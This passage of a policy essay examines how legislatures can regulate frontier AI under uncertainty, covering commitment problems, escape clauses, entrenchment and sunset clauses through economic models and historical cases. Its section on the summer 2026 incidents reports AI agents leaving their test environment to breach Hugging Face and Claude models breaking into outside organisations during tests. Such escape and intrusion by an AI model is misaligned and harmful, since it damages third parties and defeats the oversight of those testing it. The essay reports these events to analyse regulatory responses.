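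Critics of process rules also worry that the documents a company has to produce may later be used to justify stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues answer that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded people. That is a good answer for a democracy, but it does little to reassure a firm trying to predict its duties, which has to expect that some of the test results it hands over will be used against it.

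The International Center for Law & Economics draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, it recommended "strategic forbearance", which means applying existing law on fraud, discrimination and product safety while agencies gather evidence. It argues that nobody knows how people will use AI, so early rules will ban some useful things and miss some harmful ones. It also argues that existing law already covers most of the harms, and that waiting lets a regulator write a more precise rule.

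ICLE's main precedent is commercial spaceflight. It says a 2004 law kept the Federal Aviation Administration from writing safety regulations for commercial human spaceflight until 2023 unless there was a serious incident, and that a new industry grew up in the meantime. But during that period the agency still licensed launches and investigated accidents, and operators had to disclose their safety records and get passengers' written consent. This oversight is fairly close to the process regulation that Casper and colleagues want. Passenger consent also weakens the comparison with AI, because a company whose network an AI agent breaks into has not agreed to the risk.

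Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, try to get the benefits of waiting without being unprepared. They make four assumptions:

- AI could bring a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years.
- Its capabilities, its risks and the best responses to them are all deeply uncertain.
- A technology with such military importance will sooner or later need some government oversight.
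- The capacity to oversee it takes years to build.

If all four are true, a government should avoid heavy rules for now and spend very freely on the ability to write good ones. Winter and Bullock would start with reporting duties, whistleblower protection, government testing of models and better pay for technical staff. They think these measures would burden companies very little. They estimate that a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

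Anyone who rejects the first assumption has no reason to accept spending on this scale, while those who think the danger is already here will want substantive rules now. Winter and Bullock reply that the measures they propose can pass, and that supporters of stricter rules should want them anyway. They also address the worry that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them, answering that elected officials would provide oversight and that most of the measures are ways to gather information.

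They argue against early substantive rules on the grounds that regulatory regimes are "sticky", meaning difficult to change once adopted, but a badly designed reporting duty would be sticky too. They also say governments should act when it "becomes clear" that regulation is needed, but a regulator can't determine from that whether 24 percent is clear enough.

### Harms nobody reports and products nobody builds

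All of these positions depend on what regulators can see, and they see some things much better than others. Companies have reasons not to write down what goes wrong. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in court. They also mention that Microsoft never published a report on Bing Chat, which threatened some users in early 2023.

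A year without reported incidents is hard to interpret when developers may not report every incident. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, a dangerous model has an 80 percent chance of causing an incident in its first year, and a safe model never causes one. If developers report every incident, a year without reports lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If they report one incident in ten, the probability falls only to about 9 percent. A regulator would be wrong to find the lack of reports reassuring in the second case, but it may not know which case it is in.

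A rule can also do damage that nobody records. When a company drops a product because of a rule, no one files an incident report, and the customers who would have used it never find out. Occasionally a case is documented. ICLE describes how General Motors asked regulators in January 2018 to exempt a self-driving car from vehicle safety standards. The regulators took 15 months to ask for public comment, and General Motors withdrew the petition in 2020, before they had made a decision. Winter and Bullock give a much larger example, the nuclear plants that strict regulation made too expensive to build. They think cleaner air from those plants would probably have prevented hundreds of thousands of early deaths. Any such estimate depends on guesses about what companies would have built.

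Lost products can reverse the result in the worked example. If the stricter rule also prevents $40 million of useful products, its real cost before any reversal is $90 million. The break-even probability then rises from 24 to 36 percent, so the flag, at 31 percent, is no longer enough. A legislature can reduce the reporting problem by requiring reports and protecting the people who make them. But it can't require reports of products that nobody thought worth starting, so for those it has to rely on trial exemptions and comparisons with places that have different rules.

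### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and code, said it had detected an intrusion. On 21 July, OpenAI said that an AI agent it was testing had left its test environment and caused the breach. An agent is a system that carries out tasks over many steps by itself. Later accounts described a large group of agents, and a review published on 26 August by two outside research groups, Redwood Research and METR, found that roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. Anthropic also said in July that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports.

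California's SB 53 was already in force and was supposed to produce this kind of evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench bad policy and waiting can leave people exposed. But the state said the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The public learned about the breach from the company that was attacked, the developers themselves, and outside reviewers.

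Politicians and companies then cited the incidents in support of very different changes. OpenAI made the proposal closest to the facts in August, when it asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could break through another organisation's security. In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed civil and criminal liability for developers and operators whose agents hack someone (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

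Other proposals went further. Within days of OpenAI's statement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an out-of-control model. Six House members proposed independent security audits. Henrys's *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* also describes Senator Mark Warner's plan to have the National Security Agency test the most powerful models before release. Warner had proposed it before OpenAI's disclosure and cited the incident afterwards. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

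The incidents do not support all of these equally. An event is strong evidence for a claim if it would have been unlikely had the claim been false. The incidents show that agents under test can get into other companies' systems, and that at least two leading developers failed to prevent it. That is a strong case for rules on monitoring and containing models during tests. The incidents are also evidence that future systems will escape human control altogether, but people will disagree about how strong it is, because agents like these could have broken into a company even if later systems turn out to be controllable. The case for the Sanders bill therefore depends much more on what someone already believed about *p* and *H*. A shutdown power would have helped only if Homeland Security had heard about the attack while it was under way, so reporting is again the more urgent problem.

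The incidents should count for people who had asked for a high standard of evidence. In 2024, an AI agent breaking out of a test and into another company could fairly be called hypothetical. By November 2026, Singer and colleagues could list unauthorised access to outside databases among the documented concerns. There is still no comparable evidence of mass casualties, so the evidence now meets that standard for containment rules but not yet for every rule in SB 1047.

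The episode supports Casper and colleagues' argument, with one complication. OpenAI and Anthropic did disclose what had happened, and OpenAI published a detailed report, so companies do not always hide their failures. But they chose what to disclose. In a letter of 15 September, ten House members from both parties objected that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern" (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*). SB 53 also shows that passing a process rule is not enough, because too narrow a definition of a reportable incident can exclude an event that everyone later agrees was important.

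A lawsuit will test ICLE's view that existing law already covers most harms. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". If the group wins, the argument for a special liability statute gets weaker. If it loses because the law assumes a human intruder, ICLE will have another example of the outdated assumptions it criticizes elsewhere, but the remedy this time would be a new duty for developers. ICLE's spaceflight precedent also allowed regulators to step in early after a serious incident, and it would be hard to argue that the incident behind the lawsuit was not serious.

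Winter and Bullock warned that a government without its own sources of information would have to improvise. In September, Senator Chris Van Hollen was still asking OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. Winter and Bullock also feared that an unprepared government would regulate harshly, but that has not happened so far. President Trump said on 14 September that the government already had enough authority over AI companies, and later that month he signed a voluntary accord with the largest of them. In December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described federal guardrails as a task for the next Congress. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that divided government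 will leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. A developer can be fairly sure that testing rules will get stricter somewhere, but has little idea which of these bills to prepare for.

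## Why firms may not believe a promise of stable rules

A legislature that wants developers to prepare early could promise not to change its rules for a few years. Developers might not believe the promise, even if the legislators were sincere. Once developers have spent money preparing, the promise has achieved its purpose, and the legislature may do better by breaking it. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the policy that is best to announce is no longer best to carry out after others have acted on it.

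*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the standard account. In one of its examples, the government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never pay for dams and levees there, and people who believed this would build elsewhere. But people can see that the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but a government that cancelled patents for that reason would soon have fewer inventions.

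The argument applies even to a competent, far-sighted government. Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on the aims of policy, and that officials know what their actions will do and consider the whole future each time they decide. But officials who decide later have no reason to consider how expectations of their decision affected people's earlier choices, because people have already made those choices.

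Their remedy is to follow rules, but the rules can respond to events. In a footnote, they allow policy to depend on anything people can observe, so a law that set out in advance how duties would change after a certain kind of accident would count as a rule in their sense.

### A game in two steps

Suppose a firm can spend 10 to comply with a new rule. It then earns 15 if the rule stays the same, but only 6 if the government tightens it. The government does worst if the firm never spends the money.

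| What happens | Firm's gain after costs | Government's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The firm stays out | 0 | 3 |
| The firm invests and the rule stays | 5 | 8 |
| The firm invests and the government tightens | −4 | 10 |

The firm moves first. Once it has invested, the government gets 10 by tightening the rule and 8 by keeping it, so the government tightens. The firm foresees this and doesn't invest, which leaves the firm with 0 and the government with 3. Both would have been better off if the firm had invested and the government had kept the rule.

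A promise doesn't change any of the numbers in the table, so it doesn't change the result. The firm stays out because it can predict perfectly what the government will do. The option value of waiting doesn't explain this decision, since that value depends on uncertainty and the firm has none.

A government that deals with firms year after year has more reason to keep its word. If firms would never invest again after a broken promise, breaking one would gain the government 2 this year but lose it 5 in every later year. A government that expects to lose office in a few months may still break its promise to gain the 2. *The Institutions of Regulation* (Spiller and Tommasi, 2004) treats a short political horizon as one of the main conditions under which governments exploit companies that have already invested.

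### Putting a price on change

Now suppose that any change to the rule, whatever the reason for it, lowers the government's payoff by 3, since the government might have to compensate firms or might lose votes. Tightening would then give it 10 − 3 = 7, less than the 8 it gets by keeping the rule, so it keeps the rule and the firm invests. If new evidence later raises the government's gain from tightening from 10 to 14, tightening gives it 14 − 3 = 11, so it tightens.

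The firm loses 4 when that happens, and it knew the risk when it invested. If it cares only about average outcomes, it invests as long as the chance of such evidence is below about 56 percent. If the government pays the firm the 3 as compensation, the firm's loss falls to 1, and it invests as long as the chance is below about 83 percent.

If the charge were below 2, the government would tighten even in ordinary times, and if it were above 6, the government would keep the old rule even after the new evidence. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, give the risk of too large a charge as a key reason governments hold back from strong promises about their currencies, since a stronger commitment carries a larger charge for breaking it.

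Economists call a costly exit of this kind an escape clause. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann 1992) applies the idea to central banks. A government appoints a central banker who is tougher on inflation than it is, and keeps the power to dismiss the banker at a cost. In normal times this keeps inflation low. After an extreme shock the banker gives way, because otherwise the government would find dismissal worth the cost, so the government does not have to use the clause.

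In practice, nobody sets the charge at exactly 3. In later work on "audience costs", Lohmann argues that overriding an institution does some political damage, though not an unlimited amount, and that the damage depends on whether the public notices and cares. A government would probably suffer less political damage from narrowing an AI law through a technical definition than from repealing it, even if both had the same effect on a developer.

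Doubts about an escape clause can also be self-fulfilling. Developers who expect a stricter security rule may delay their security work until they know what the rule will require. That leaves more models badly protected, which gives the government a stronger reason to tighten the rule. Similarly, when traders expected some governments to devalue their pegged currencies, defending the peg became so expensive that devaluing was sensible.

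### Limits the regulator cannot move

A charge makes sense for large, rare changes. If a regulator adjusts a rule often, it can instead have bounded discretion, meaning it chooses freely within limits it cannot change itself.

Suppose the right strictness for a security rule lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the regulator learns the right value, but it always wants to set the rule 0.2 above it, perhaps because people blame it for accidents and never for products the rule keeps off the market. Society's loss is the square of the gap between the rule and the right value.

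With full discretion, the regulator always sets the rule 0.2 too high, so the loss is 0.040. If the legislature fixes the rule at 0.5, the regulator can't overshoot, but it also can't use what it knows, and the average loss is 0.083. A ceiling of 0.8 does better than both. When the right value is below 0.6, which happens 60 percent of the time, the ceiling doesn't bind and the loss is still 0.040. When the right value is higher, the rule is 0.8, which is at most 0.2 from the right value, and the average loss is about 0.013. The overall average is 0.6 × 0.040 + 0.4 × 0.013, or about 0.029.

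The best ceiling depends on how far the regulator tends to overshoot.

| Overshoot | Best ceiling | Loss with ceiling | Loss with full discretion | Loss with rule fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

A regulator with a small bias hardly needs a ceiling. At a bias of 0.5, the best ceiling always binds, so it is in effect a fixed rule. For a regulator that is 0.2 too lenient, the legislature needs a floor at 0.2 instead. If the legislature doesn't know which kind of regulator it will get, it can set both limits, because a floor of 0.2 never affects the strict regulator and a ceiling of 0.8 never affects the lenient one. This also tells firms the strictest and loosest rules they have to plan for.

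This is a version of what economists call the delegation problem, which Bengt Holmström set out in the late 1970s. A principal who can't check what an agent knows decides only which actions the agent may take. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) studies a central bank that has private knowledge of the economy and is tempted to claim repeatedly that conditions justify a stimulus. It finds that a cap on inflation is enough, although earlier work had suggested that the best arrangement would be complicated. The cap gets lower as the temptation grows, and the bank should have no discretion if the temptation is severe and its private knowledge is unimportant.

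The result depends on several assumptions. In the model of Athey and colleagues, everybody agrees on what counts as a good outcome, and what the central bank learns in one period doesn't help it predict the next. The bank's information must also satisfy a technical condition on how likely different values are. Without that condition, the best policy can depend on the bank's past reports. Most importantly, the cap has to hold. If the legislature can be persuaded to raise it every year, the time inconsistency problem only moves from the regulator to the legislature.

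A ceiling is also harder to set for frontier AI, because nobody knows the range of rules that might turn out to be right. If a new capability makes 1.5 the right strictness, a ceiling of 0.8 produces a loss of 0.49, about twelve times the loss under full discretion. A ceiling on AI rules therefore needs its own escape clause, so that the legislature can raise it after a real surprise but faces some penalty for doing so.

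### Telephone companies

A telephone company is easy for a government to exploit. Its cables are worth little anywhere else, so it will keep running them as long as revenue covers operating costs. A government can win votes by holding prices down to that level, but then the company never recovers its investment. Jamaica did something like this after independence in 1962. According to Spiller's *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*, the government told the Jamaica Telephone Company that it would allow no more price increases and wanted to replace the company's licence with a less generous one. The parent company stopped investing. By the early 1970s, under a new owner and a new regulator, price limits had again made private utilities unwilling to invest, and the state eventually took them over.

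*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compared telecommunications in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom to see what persuades companies to invest. It found that many kinds of regulatory procedure could work, as long as something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily. Without that restraint, long-term investment did not happen. A country with weak institutions could still convince companies to invest, but it might need rigid rules that left its regulators very little discretion.

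The United Kingdom had a fairly flexible system with no constitutional protection against regulatory discretion, yet investment rose sharply. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector*, credit the courts' tradition of upholding contracts, supported by several safeguards that were weak on their own but reinforced one another. The regulator still tightened British Telecom's price cap over the years. Spiller reports that Argentina, by contrast, privatised its telephone network before designing a regulator, that the government unilaterally changed the licences within months, and that only three outside investors had wanted to take over the companies.

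Jamaica chose the rigid approach when it privatised its telephone network. Its 1988 licences ran for 25 years and guaranteed the telephone company, which the British firm Cable & Wireless soon controlled, an after-tax return of 17.5 to 20 percent on equity. In 1992 Spiller warned that such generous terms might tempt a later government to renegotiate, and one did. *Embedding Regulatory Autonomy* (Stirton and Lodge, 2002) describes how that government licensed competitors and argued in court that the original licences were unconstitutional. In 1999 Cable & Wireless agreed to give up its monopoly in stages.

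Stirton and Lodge are sceptical of Levy and Spiller's favourable view of the licences, because the legal basis for the monopoly was doubtful from the start and the company could not use the courts to keep competitors out. Spiller and Sampson, in *Regulation, institutions and commitment*, had defended the arrangement as second best, given Jamaica's institutions, and pointed to much better service. The two views can be reconciled, since the licences did attract investment but lasted eleven of the promised 25 years. Cable & Wireless also had its own reasons to settle, because American regulators had ordered a cut in the fee it earned on calls from the United States, from 57.5 cents a minute to 19, and the new law strengthened its position in other ways.

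Five case studies from one industry can't show how much each safeguard contributed. But the Jamaican licences were about as rigid as a government's promise can be, and they still gave way when technology and politics changed.

### Spain's solar tariffs

In 2007 Spain promised solar plants, through Royal Decree 661/2007, a fixed price for their electricity, well above the market price, for 25 years. Companies built more than two gigawatts of solar capacity in 2008 alone, several times what the government had planned for 2010. Consumers were already paying less than the electricity system cost to run, and the solar payments added to a debt that later passed €25 billion.

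Between 2010 and 2014 Spain cut the payments and then abolished the tariffs, for existing plants as well as new ones. It replaced them with a payment meant to give each plant a "reasonable return". Like the telephone companies, the owners still had reason to keep operating at lower prices, because they could not move their panels and sunlight is free.

According to the Chambers legal guide *Investor–State Arbitration 2025* (2025), Spain defended the cuts as necessary and proportionate, particularly for the stability of the energy market. It did have new information, since the scheme was costing far more than planned and the country was in a recession. But much of the cost arose because the government itself had set a high price without effectively limiting how many plants could claim it. In the game's terms, Spain claimed that new evidence had made changing the rule worth 14 to it, and the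 investors replied that the change was still worth 10.

*Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (Silván and Manzanedo, 2025) reports that Spanish courts dismissed nearly all the investors' claims. Foreign investors could also demand compensation before international tribunals under the Energy Charter Treaty. Daily Jus' *2025 Arbitration Year in Review Spain* (2026) counts 52 such claims, of which Spain had lost 27, though several of those losses were still under challenge. Two companies with identical plants could therefore have very different protection, depending on where their owners were based.

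Spain has not paid many of the awards that investors won against it. Daily Jus puts the number of unpaid awards at between 15 and 24, worth about $1.5 billion. Euro Weekly News' *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (2026) estimates more than €2.3 billion, including interest and legal costs. Spain has resisted payment with some help from EU law, under which tribunals have no jurisdiction over disputes between a member state and investors from another member state, and a Swedish court declared one award invalid on that ground. Courts elsewhere have mostly favoured the investors. An Australian court ordered Spain to pay more than €469 million on four awards, and Mealey's *Investor Can Enforce Award Worth More Than $156M Against Spain, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an American judge allowed two European investors to pursue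 Spanish assets. Spain did pay €32 million to JGC, a Japanese company, in June 2025, roughly four years after its award (Chambers).

The treaty was supposed to penalize a government for breaking the promise, like the charge of 3 in the game. But a penalty deters a government only if it expects to face it. If it expects to face the charge only half the time, the average charge is 1.5, which is less than the 2 it gains by tightening the rules. A charge that comes years later may also fall on a different government.

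Spain also lost some of its reputation as a stable place to invest. Companies built very little new solar capacity there for several years after the cuts. Building picked up strongly from 2019, but by then panels had become so cheap that many projects needed little subsidy, so their investors relied much less on promises about tariffs. The recovery therefore doesn't show that Spain had regained investors' trust.

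### Two ways to break a promise about AI

A government can break a promise of stable AI rules by tightening or loosening them. Suppose Congress promised developers five years of disclosure duties and nothing more. Without a serious accident, members would gain little by breaking that promise. After one, they could gain a great deal, and even a careful developer could do little to prevent this, because the accident might happen at another company. A rush of bills followed the Hugging Face breach, so developers would be sensible to expect a promise of light rules to last only until the next serious accident.

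If an accident reveals a real danger, the relevant rule should change, and a developer that expects this has a reason to build better safeguards early. But a hurried legislature does damage when it also tightens rules unrelated to the accident. A law could guard against that by letting an agency add monitoring duties after an accident while leaving product bans to the legislature.

A promise of strict rules can be just as hard to believe. Suppose a state announces that from 2028 no large developer may release a model without passing an outside audit. Preparing in time costs a developer 10, and an unprepared developer would lose 25 in sales if the state kept to the date. A developer therefore prepares only if it thinks the chance that the state will keep to the date is above 40 percent. If developers put that chance at 30 percent, none of them prepares. At the deadline, the state must either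 keep every new model off the market while foreign rivals sell theirs, or postpone the audit. As in the flood plain example, it will probably give in and postpone.

Any developer that did prepare would have wasted much of its 10, like the companies that prepared on time for the EU's high-risk duties. Competitors put similar pressure on companies' own promises. In 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short.

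A ceiling on strictness does not help the developer that prepared for the audit. That developer would need a floor, such as a clause letting the state simplify the audit but not abolish it before 2031. The legislature could repeal the clause too, but it would have to do so openly, which would be politically harder.

### Where the comparison with utilities fails

Frontier developers differ in relevant ways from telephone companies and solar farms. Spiller and Tommasi describe utilities as combining large investments that have no other use, economies of scale that leave room for few suppliers, and products that nearly every voter buys. They contrast utilities with steel mills, which are also hard to use for anything else but make a product whose price few voters know or care about. Spiller adds that companies whose assets have other uses, or that sell mainly abroad, usually don't need special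 protection before they will invest.

On that test, frontier AI is closer to steel than to telephones. A developer can use its chips for other work or rent them out, and it will replace them within a few years. It can run a model from another country if export rules allow, and it sells worldwide. Frontier AI has few suppliers and very many users, but chatbot prices are not yet an election issue. Governments should therefore not need to offer 25-year licences to attract AI investment, and the continued investment boom during the export-control reversals suggests the same.

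Delay is more harmful when an asset is short-lived. If a new rule keeps a power plant idle for one of its 30 years, the plant loses about 3 percent of its working life. A model that competitors will overtake in 18 months loses two thirds of its useful life if a rule delays it for a year. A regulator can therefore seriously harm a developer by approving a model slowly, even if the rule doesn't change.

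Firms' ability to go elsewhere also affects which promises are believable. A telephone company can't leave, so research on utilities focuses mainly on the risk that governments will regulate them too harshly. An AI developer can build its next data centre elsewhere or withhold a product from a market, which gives a government some reason to keep a promise of light rules but makes a promise of strict rules harder to believe. The effect has limits, because existing data centres and their power connections stay where they are, and a developer that moves its offices out of New York still has to obey New York's law to sell there.

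The compliance system a developer builds for one law is the part of its business most like a telephone network, because it may be worth little anywhere else. But it doesn't last for decades as a telephone network does. A promise to keep rules stable for two or three years would cover much of the system's useful life, and a government could keep that promise far more easily than Jamaica could keep a 25-year one.

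## Why a democracy keeps the power to change its laws

A legislature could make a promise of stable rules more believable by giving up its power to change them. Lawyers call this entrenchment, which means making a law harder to repeal than it was to pass, so that it binds later majorities.

In 1846 Ohio's legislature agreed to make the town of Canfield the permanent seat of Mahoning County if the residents gave land and $5,000 towards public buildings, which they did. In 1874 a later legislature moved the seat to Youngstown. Canfield's supporters sued, and in 1879 the US Supreme Court ruled against them because the first legislature had no power to stop a later one from reversing its decision. According to Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, the Court still regards this rule as an axiom. They want to abolish it, and they point out that the scholars who defend it all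 prefer different reasons for it.

### The argument and its critics

One reason is that voters in 2030 will have the same right to govern themselves as voters in 2026. A majority may set the rules because it is the majority, and coming first gives it no better claim than a later one. Michael Klarman, a legal scholar whom Posner and Vermeule quote, calls entrenchment "inconsistent with the democratic principle that present majorities rule themselves".

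Posner and Vermeule reply that legislatures bind their successors all the time by other means. Suppose Congress wants to convince a foreign adversary that the United States will stay strong. It could pass a large military budget that only a two-thirds majority may cut, or it could station troops abroad, knowing that later governments will find it politically hard to bring them home. Later majorities might prefer the budget rule, but if the law forbids entrenchment, Congress can only send the troops. The example shows that entrenchment is less unusual than it sounds, but a later majority can still bring the troops home if it accepts the political consequences, whereas even a 60 percent majority could not cut the budget.

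Later voters also tend to know more, though how much more depends on the subject. Posner and Vermeule's simplest case for entrenchment is a government loan, where a lender might charge less interest if only a supermajority could cancel the debt. Later voters will have learned little about whether a government should repay its debts, but legislators in 2030 will know a great deal about frontier AI that nobody knows now. They may also be voting in a panic after an accident, but a waiting period would deal with that better than a permanent obstacle to changing the law.

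Entrenchment also lets a rule's supporters keep it after they have become a minority. If a chamber of 100 members passes a law with 51 votes and requires a two-thirds vote to repeal it, 34 members can later keep it in force against the other 66. Elections would then matter less, and every majority would have a reason to entrench its whole programme before losing office. Requiring two thirds to pass such a law would be fairer, but it would not help later voters who have learned that the law was a mistake.

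An ordinary statute lasts until somebody repeals it. Posner and Vermeule describe this as a compromise between laws that expire at the end of every session and laws that nobody can repeal. They argue that Congress should be able to set expiry dates where a subject needs flexibility and entrench laws where it needs stability. By that test, most frontier AI rules should have expiry dates. Gilbert (2019) writes in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* that legal scholars have long studied the conflict between reliance and majority rule but have made little progress in resolving it.

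Constitutions also bind later majorities, and few supporters of democracy object to all of those limits. But adopting a constitution usually takes much wider agreement than passing a statute, and the constitutional limits with the best justifications protect things majority rule needs, such as free elections and free speech, or people who cannot protect themselves by voting. These reasons do not justify preventing a later majority from changing a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

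Even a valid entrenched law might give developers less certainty than they expect, because a majority that can't repeal a law can often get around it. Posner and Vermeule imagine an entrenched ban on bicycles in a park. Legislators could call newer models "shmicycles", tell the park police to concentrate on litter, or close the park and reopen it as a recreational area. Posner and Vermeule answer this objection by noting that courts deal with evasion of ordinary laws every day, but they take no position on whether courts should enforce entrenched laws. A developer with an entrenched exemption from audits might therefore still have to hand over the same documents in a "security inspection".

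Legislatures can use milder obstacles, such as requiring hearings first or limiting when members may consider a bill. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) remarks that nobody thinks all such rules are improper. A government can also promise by contract to pay if it changes the rules. In the 1980s, federal regulators offered healthy savings institutions favourable accounting treatment to persuade them to take over failing ones. Congress ended that treatment in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government was liable for breaking its contracts, although Congress had been free to change the law. A developer that has relied only on a statute has no such contract.

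### Rules built to survive an election

Politicians who can't formally entrench a law can still write it so that their successors will struggle to undo it. The political scientist Terry Moe argued that groups do this because they expect to lose power eventually. According to adambrown.info's summary of his 1989 essay, *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, a group that fears losing power can write detailed legislation that tightly limits what an agency may do and how it decides. The group accepts that this will make the agency less effective, because its opponents could use a flexible agency just as easily once they took power.

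Suppose a party values a flexible AI rule at 10 per term, because an agency can keep it up to date, and a rigid version at 7. If the party loses the next election, its successor can remove the flexible rule's requirements within weeks. Undoing the rigid rule would require a new statute, which the successor probably couldn't pass. The rigid rule is therefore worth 14 to the party over two terms, while the flexible rule is worth 10 now and another 10 only if the party wins again. If its chance of losing is above 60 percent, the party prefers the rigid rule, and the public gets the worse rule in both terms, whoever wins.

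When a bill's supporters need opponents' votes, opponents add to the problem by asking for procedures that slow the agency down. Legislators may write a detailed, rigid law only because they are unsure who will win the next election, so companies should not read such a law as a sign that legislators were sure of the facts.

In 1989 Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle described a trade-off between two kinds of drift. Agency drift occurs when officials move away from what the legislature wanted. A legislature can limit it by controlling the agency's budget and overruling its decisions. But later legislatures inherit these powers and may use them for other purposes, which is legislative drift. Independence gives an agency more protection from later politicians but makes it harder to correct. Shepsle (1999) criticised reformers who see politics mainly as a source of problems, and called designing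 schemes to insulate economic policy from politics "wrong-headed".

The effect of a law can drift even when nobody amends it. A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. According to an abstract from Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Seminar in Political Economy*, delegating decisions to an agency helps governments keep up with such changes, so insulating a rule from politicians can make this drift worse.

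Some laws last because they create groups that want to keep them. Congress deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978 and later closed the agency that had set the fares. New airlines started up, so bringing back regulation would have meant building a new agency against the industry's wishes. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but no organised group owed its existence to the simpler code. Congress raised the top rate within five years and gradually added new breaks. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) examines William Eskridge and John Ferejohn's related theory that landmark statutes grow out of successful social movements and last partly because of the agencies set up to carry them out.

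AI audit requirements may become durable in the same way. From 2028, the Illinois law will give auditing firms a reason to defend its audit requirement, and developers that have paid for an audit may want their competitors to pay as well. This support would make the requirement more predictable, but it would also protect the requirement if the audits turned out to be useless.

### Who asks for certainty

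Companies that ask for consistent rules are often describing a real problem. At the December debate in Washington, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do so. A company can't resolve that conflict by planning better.

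But a call for certainty can also be a way to ask for lighter rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumes would follow. The estimate is therefore weak evidence for the value of certainty, since the same reasoning would also show a gain from abolishing a strict state law that had not changed in ten years.

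ICLE asks for both certainty and flexibility. Its recommendations to the White House include a federal override of state laws on the design, development and training of AI models, along with sunset clauses and periodic reviews for future AI regulations. They set no expiry date for the override. If Congress adopted the override and the sunset clauses but later failed to agree on a renewal, the regulations would lapse, the states would still be unable to act, and developers would face no AI-specific rules. ICLE could reply that general laws on fraud and product safety would still apply.

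Companies have used flexibility to weaken rules in Europe and Colorado. Mondaq reports that the EU proposed postponing its duties for high-risk AI amid growing pressure from business and lobby groups. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and later postponed it until June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law. Before any court ruled, the state replaced it with one based on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

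One way to judge a company's call for certainty or flexibility is to ask whether it would accept the same procedure if it led to stricter rules. A company that wants to freeze state laws for three years because it needs a stable plan should also accept a three-year ban on weakening federal audits.

### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a stated date unless the legislature renews it. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that every law should expire after about 19 years, because he had calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead by then. Madison replied that as a law neared expiry, everyone whose property depended on it would be drawn into "the most violent struggles" over whether to revive it.

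A sunset clause mainly shifts the need for a majority from a law's opponents to its supporters. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have an 80 percent chance of favouring a law on its expiry date, and that these chances are independent. All three must agree to renew the law, so it has about a 51 percent chance of surviving. If it had no expiry date, opponents would need all three to repeal it, and the chance of that is below 1 percent. The real gap is smaller because one party often controls more than one of the three, but it is still large.

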